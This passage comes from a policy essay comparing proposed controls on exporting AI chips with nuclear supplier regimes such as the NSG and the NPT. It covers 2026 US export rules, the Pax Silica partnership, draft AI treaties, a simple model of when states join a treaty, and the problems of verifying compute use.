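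Chinese production was small when the H20 dispute began. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China. By August 2026, James wrote that domestic chips dominated the Chinese market. Chinese chipmakers were winning the orders, partly because Beijing limited imports, but they could not necessarily meet all of the country's demand. As long as Chinese buyers are short of computing power, China will have few good chips to spare for export, so it is not yet a supplier to other countries on the scale that France and Russia were to India.

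### The rules in late 2026

Two days after Kress announced the halt, a new American rule took effect. It formally ended the diffusion rule and dealt with a gap that Ansari had described, which was that a Chinese company barred from buying chips could rent them in another country. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

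An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count together. Existing centres above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to keep these customers. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, which BIS considers less of a threat.

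The requirement also applies after the chips are sold. A data centre that takes on Chinese customers years after buying its chips needs a licence at that point, even if the chips are inside a foreign-made machine. Britain's "contamination" proposal of 1975 would have extended nuclear inspections in much the same way. But IAEA inspectors would have checked the nuclear plants, while BIS depends largely on sellers and data centres to investigate their own customers.

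For ordinary purchases, the rule returns to the 2023 list of countries to which exports need a licence and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS warns countries that "tolerate evasion" to expect consequences such as import restrictions or a lower status under American export law, whereas the NSG has nothing similar.

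India is not among the five listed countries, so it again faces no country-wide licence requirement. It did not have to promise anything about AI safety to regain that position or, as far as the published rules show, anything else. Unlike the 2008 exemption, this treatment depends on one government, whose Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting colleagues.

All of these rules are regulations, which the Commerce Department can issue without advance notice under a 2018 export control law. Some members of Congress want firmer rules. In July 2026 they moved to add three measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review chip sales to China, the Chip Security Act would require chips to report their location, and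 the Match Act would press allies to align their controls on chipmaking machines. The AI Overwatch Act would make it harder for a president alone to strike bargains like the H200 sales. The Match Act suggests that its sponsors found Dutch and Japanese cooperation incomplete.

### Pax Silica, with India inside

Pax Silica is the closest equivalent to a suppliers' group for chips. The United States founded it in December 2025 to strengthen AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. India joined in February 2026, at the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi. Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands had signed up by June, when the group had more than twenty supporters, as IANS reports in *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

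The group's declared aims are mostly commercial. At the June meeting, the American official in charge, Jacob Helberg, favoured a "pro-growth" approach to AI over restrictions. The United States committed $50 million in aid and announced a system called Pax Pass to speed the movement of valuable goods between members. In November, India, the United States and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity (Open Magazine, *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*, 2026). They agreed to treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

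The members of Pax Silica cooperate on supply but have not set common conditions for selling chips to outsiders. Membership does not guarantee access either. Singapore was among the first to sign, yet it now needs American export licences, which the United States decides on its own whether to grant.

India's membership in Pax Silica is a marked change from its long wait to join the NSG. The United States again wanted India as a partner against China. If Pax Silica ever negotiated export conditions, India would take part in the talks from the start, and the other members would need to persuade India to agree to the conditions before applying them to anyone else.

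## Denying chips to states outside an AI treaty

No government makes joining an AI treaty a condition of buying its chips, and no treaty yet limits how powerful AI may become. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is a voluntary international commitment on AI safety. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. They promised to develop common tests for the most capable models and to warn one another about serious incidents. The text contains no penalties and does not mention chips, and developers need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the commitment has no means of enforcement. Japan and the Netherlands signed, but China and the other main chip suppliers (the United States, Taiwan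 and South Korea) are not on the list.

Some researchers want suppliers to go further and withhold chips from states that refuse inspection, much as nuclear suppliers withheld reactors.

### Three proposals

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on Article III of the NPT. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for training the largest models. Members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. A state that later complied could start buying again.

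*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses humans. Its members could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders.

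*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assesses many ways to check compliance with such agreements, including multilateral export controls. Under these controls, members would keep a shared list of restricted countries, and a sale to one of them would in effect need a licence from an international authority.

| | Secure Chips Agreement | Draft superintelligence treaty | Multilateral export controls |
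|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for refusing a sale | The agency has not found the buyer's state compliant | The buyer's state is not a party | The buyer's state is on the restricted list, or missing from an approved list |
| Inspection | Reports and model tests at first, later random checks in the largest data centres | Continuous on-site checks of any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent | None in itself, but inspectors could separately count chips and monitor data centres |
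| Renting chips remotely | Allowed, with reports on large jobs | Allowed on monitored chips, though members could ban it | No specific rule |

Belfield would introduce denial only as the last of four stages. The first is a registry of advanced chips, which could start with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Audits and on-chip security features would follow. He expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China.

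Outsiders stand to lose far more under the draft by Scher and colleagues. They would also need the coalition's authorisation to import ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including those in current phones and laptops. Chipmaking machines are subject to stricter rules even among members, because a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave.

Denying chips to states outside a treaty can also be useful even when it persuades none of them to join. Scher and Thiergart point out that if export controls keep chips in fewer countries, an agreement needs fewer governments to admit inspectors. But they doubt that shared controls could survive if a member later decided to break them.

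### When would an outsider join?

A simple model helps show how exemptions weaken the pressure to join the treaty. Suppose full access to chips is worth B to an outside state, and the state would lose C by accepting the treaty's conditions, where C includes the burden of inspections and the value of any AI projects it has to give up. If the state joins, it gets B − C.

If it stays out, it can replace a share s of the supply through other sellers, its own factories or smuggling, which is worth sB. It gets the rest, (1 − s)B, only if the suppliers later exempt it. If the chance of an exemption is e, staying out is worth sB + e(1 − s)B on average. The state therefore joins if

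B − C > sB + e(1 − s)B,

which simplifies to

(1 − s)(1 − e)B > C.

The left side is the value that the state can neither replace nor expect to receive through an exemption. Suppose, for illustration, that B is 100, C is 40 and s is 0.3. With no chance of an exemption, the left side is 70, so the state joins. With a 50% chance, it falls to 35, below C, and the state stays out even though the suppliers have not yet exempted anyone.

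The table shows the left side for other values. The state joins where the number is above 40.

| Share the state can replace | No chance of exemption | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 67.5 | 45 |
| 30% | 70 | 52.5 | 35 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 25 |

A state that can replace half of its chip supply stays out of the treaty once the chance of an exemption reaches 20%. For a state that can replace only a tenth, the threshold is about 56%. Exemptions are therefore most likely to keep states out when those states have good alternatives, which is also when the suppliers' own exporters are most likely to ask for exemptions.

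The prospect of an exemption affects only states that would otherwise join. In the example where s is 0.3 and the chance of an exemption is 50%, these are states with costs between 35 and 70. India would probably have stayed out of the NPT even with no hope of an exemption.

The model also assumes that an exemption is immediate and has no conditions. India waited sixteen years after the 1992 rule and had to open eight more reactors to inspection. If an exemption comes late enough to halve its value, staying out is worth 47.5 in the example, less than the 60 from joining, so the state joins after all. Requiring inspections in return for the exemption has a similar effect. If they lower the state's payoff by K, the condition for joining becomes (1 − s)(1 − e)B > C − eK, and with an even chance of an exemption the state joins as long as K is more than 10.

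In practice, these quantities affect one another. Years of denial encourage a state to build its own industry, which raises s. An exemption for one country makes other states more hopeful of getting one, and a large country that suppliers want as an ally has good reason to expect one from the start. The model also leaves out pressures such as sanctions, and any safety the state gains from a treaty that restrains its rivals. It assumes that a state that joins will comply, but Iraq joined the NPT and violated it.

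### How chips differ from reactor fuel

Very few sellers make the best chips, but how much of the denied supply a state could replace depends heavily on whether China belongs to the group. Belfield's agreement would leave China outside, free to sell to anyone the members refused, as it did when it supplied fuel for India's Tarapur reactors in 1995. China has few good chips to spare now, but that could change while the treaty is in force. The draft by Scher and colleagues removes this problem by making China one of the two leading members, but it is much harder to negotiate.

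#### Renewing the stock

Unlike reactors, chips need no refuelling, but Belfield argues that they are hard to stockpile because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months.

That argument is good if AI keeps advancing under the treaty, but much weaker if the treaty halts progress. If members may not train anything above a fixed limit, an outsider can overtake them with old chips, so the newer ones it can't buy matter less. Its chips would wear out, but a state that had stocked up before the treaty could have several years to use them.

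#### Smuggling and hidden data centres

A smuggler can carry a valuable quantity of AI chips in a suitcase, whereas India smuggled heavy water by the tonne. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. On their assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months. The chips would cost roughly $310 million, which many governments could afford.

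They would also use about 13 megawatts of power, judging by Scher and Thiergart's figure for a larger cluster. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre of that size. They are unsure about one with 1,000 chips, and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find. A government could also try to hide a large project by splitting it among several sites, because sites with around 5,000 chips each may be able to train a model together.

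#### What inspectors could count

Inspectors could borrow many of the IAEA's methods. They could count chips, film the doors and compare a data centre's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. Ordinary serial numbers would not be enough, because a government could fake them.

Counting chips tells inspectors much less than weighing plutonium does. They may notice if plutonium has been diverted, because less of it remains, but a forbidden training run leaves every chip in place. To detect one, inspectors need a record of how the chips were used and a way to check it. They could rerun parts of the recorded work and see whether the results match, but this requires a computing facility that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

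Software can also be used to look for signs of training in a data centre's power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to deceive them. Chips that reliably recorded their own work would help more, but by one estimate he cites, they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy in sufficient numbers. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors inside data centres at first.

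#### Renting instead of buying

A state outside the treaty can use chips without importing them by renting time in a foreign data centre. The nearest nuclear equivalent is buying electricity from a neighbour's inspected reactor. The supplier keeps the equipment and can cut off the customer within minutes, which gives it more control than a sale would. But the customer can download the model it trains, which is more dangerous than electricity.

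The draft treaty allows rental because the chips remain under inspection, but rental also makes it easier for states to stay out. Suppose renting lets the outsider in the earlier example replace 60% of what it would get from full supply, instead of 30%. Even with no chance of an exemption, the left side falls from 70 to 40, and the state no longer gains by joining. Suppliers that mainly want to prevent dangerous training should prefer rental to sale, while those that mainly want more members have a reason to restrict both.

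To make rental safe, inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as who is renting them, because a customer can split a large job into smaller ones or spread it over several providers.

### Cheaper training and copied abilities

Uranium enrichment has become cheaper over the decades, but a bomb still takes kilograms of material. The computing needed to train a capable model has no such fixed minimum. When Belfield wrote in 2024, 10²⁶ operations had become a common threshold for extra scrutiny, and he expected regulators to raise it. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations to train. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ would have missed them.

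Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about two and a half years. At the older estimate of threefold a year, which Scher and colleagues use, the same reduction would take just over four years. The draft treaty lets anyone keep sixteen H100s without inspection, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in about two years.

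backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that it covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more. The calculation above may also be too pessimistic about small clusters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, one technique saves 10% of the computing power on a small run but makes a large run four times as efficient. An outsider with few chips would get less from such advances than the companies that discovered them.

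A country needs chips not only to train models but also to run them for millions of users and to test new ideas. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Denying chips to a country outside the treaty can therefore limit how widely it uses AI and how fast it improves its methods, even after it can train a dangerous model. This helps preserve the economic pressure to join the treaty, but it offers less protection against a single dangerous project.

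The members could lower their limits as training becomes more efficient. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel do so whenever a model reaches a given ability with less computing power. But the members would then have to find smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban much of the research that makes training more efficient as well. States outside the treaty would not have agreed to that ban, so they could continue the research with whatever chips they had.

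Outsiders can also get around denial through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a great many questions. The developer gains some of the stronger model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. Sellers of reactor fuel face no comparable problem. Members that refused to sell chips to outsiders but let them use the members' best models would give away part of what the ban was meant to protect. Scher and colleagues mention cutting off outsiders' access to models as a possible further step. Doing so would make denial more effective, but would also deprive outsiders of harmless uses such as translation and medical advice.

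### Rules for a group of chip suppliers

#### Criteria and votes

A group of suppliers could name the countries it will supply or publish conditions that any country can meet. Published conditions give outsiders something to work towards, but they do little to settle who is eligible if any one member can still refuse an applicant that meets them, as the dispute over NSG membership showed. A better rule would let a technical body certify that a buyer meets the conditions and require suppliers to treat it as eligible unless a large majority objected.

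Under the draft treaty, a technical body authorises chip sales, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Six governments briefly held up India's exemption in 2008, but a small group of objectors could not hold up an exemption that both powers wanted. The vetoes might keep the number of exemptions low, but the two powers could also trade favours, with each accepting an exemption for the other's partner.

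A supplier group could use different voting rules for its two most important decisions, requiring consensus to exempt a state outside the treaty but letting a minority of members suspend the exemption. The main suppliers would be hard to persuade, since the United States or China would probably insist on consensus, as France did in the 1970s.

#### Ending supply automatically

A chip agreement could list events that immediately end supply, which the 2008 exemption did not do. These could include turning away inspectors or failing to account for a large number of chips. Members would then have to vote to resume sales, so a government that wanted to protect a customer would need to win that vote, rather than just block a decision to stop sales.

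The events that trigger a cutoff need to be easy to establish. If a flag from a software classifier were enough, some innocent buyers would lose their supply. Suspending new deliveries while still allowing maintenance of inspected chips would give a cut-off buyer some reason to keep admitting inspectors.

#### Expiry dates

Exemptions could also expire unless the members renewed them. If the 2008 exemption had lasted five years, India would have needed every member's consent again in 2013, and suppliers could have asked about its breeder reactor or its production of weapons material. Inspection rights should outlast the supply agreement, unlike at Tarapur, where they expired with it.

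Short terms make buyers worry about future supply, so they invest in alternatives. This should be less of a problem with chips than with fuel, since a data centre can keep running after chip deliveries stop.

Suppliers might even sell chips that expire. Belfield describes a chip that needs a regularly renewed electronic certificate and slows down or stops without one. This would give the seller continuing influence, like that of a fuel supplier. Scher and Thiergart think such licences may be possible on current chips but are very unlikely to resist a determined government unless cameras or similar measures protect them. Many buyers would also dislike letting a foreign government switch off their data centres, and might prefer a slower chip made at home.

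#### Partial inspection

Suppliers could sell to a state outside the treaty that admitted inspectors only to the data centres housing the imported chips. Like item-specific safeguards, this arrangement would let imports free up domestic supplies for uninspected use. An outsider with 10,000 domestically made chips, roughly as fast as H100s and busy with ordinary commercial work, could import 10,000 more, put them under inspection and move the commercial work to them. It could then use its own chips for a secret training run without breaking the rules on the imported ones.

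The argument resembles the one about India's freed uranium, but the risk may be greater because the outsider in this example could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

Suppliers could reduce the risk by demanding inspection of every large cluster in the country, including those built from home-made chips, without requiring the state to sign the rest of the treaty. They could also sell chips with restricted connections to other chips, which can run existing models but work poorly together to train new ones. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising and think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. The buyer could still run its existing models on these chips and free its home-made chips for training, so suppliers would still need to demand inspection of the home-made clusters.

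### When an exemption might be worth it

The case for flexibility is strongest for states that would not join the treaty on any terms the suppliers could offer. Refusing them chips does not bring them in, and it gives them more reason to build an industry that nobody inspects. An exemption could give inspectors some access and keep the state dependent on foreign chips. It might also keep the group together, since a supplier that badly wants to supply an ally with AI chips may leave if the rules allow no exceptions. Supporters of India's exemption made a similar argument.

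One argument against exempting a state that will never sign the treaty is that suppliers can't easily tell it from one that is holding out for an exemption. Any outsider that hopes for an exemption has a reason to say it will never sign. If suppliers believe it, others will make the same claim, and members that accepted the full conditions may ask why they did.

Whether an exemption is acceptable also depends on the harm it could allow. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT, and argue that a treaty on superintelligence could not survive even one such failure. On that view, an exemption that leaves any large cluster uninspected is unacceptable. Someone more worried about misuse of ordinary models could reasonably accept it, because one more country with such models would add to an existing danger without being decisive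 by itself.

A sensible exemption would therefore be worse than treaty membership for any state willing to join. It could let the state buy fewer chips than members can and require inspection of all its large clusters, without giving it a vote. India's exemption required less inspection than joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have.

### Who gives the suppliers the right?

Belfield acknowledges that governments may see his agreement as arrogant and as letting only some states have a dangerous technology. Importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent losing access under rules they had no part in writing. The NSG has drawn similar complaints, but they have more force here because AI may come to affect most of a country's economy. The United States has also openly used its chip controls since 2022 to stay ahead, so other governments have reason to suspect that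 a safety condition would serve the same purpose.

Even a supplier that cares only about results has reason to care whether a treaty looks imposed from abroad, because a government that must defend such a treaty at home will find it politically harder to sign. Argentina and Brazil found inspection easier to accept when they could present it as their own arrangement.

The draft treaty's training limits and inspections would also apply to the United States and China, which addresses part of the objection. That is fairer than the NPT, which lets five countries keep their weapons. But at first only these two countries would sit on the governing council, and they would decide whether to admit other countries. Suppliers would have a stronger case for denying chips if many importing countries endorsed the conditions before any supplier withheld them, as the NPT parties endorsed full-scope safeguards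 in 1995.

They could also make supply depend on inspections without requiring the buyer to sign the treaty, as the NSG's 1992 rule did. They would need an arrangement like this for Taiwan, whose disputed status would complicate signing. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but IAEA inspectors visit its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.
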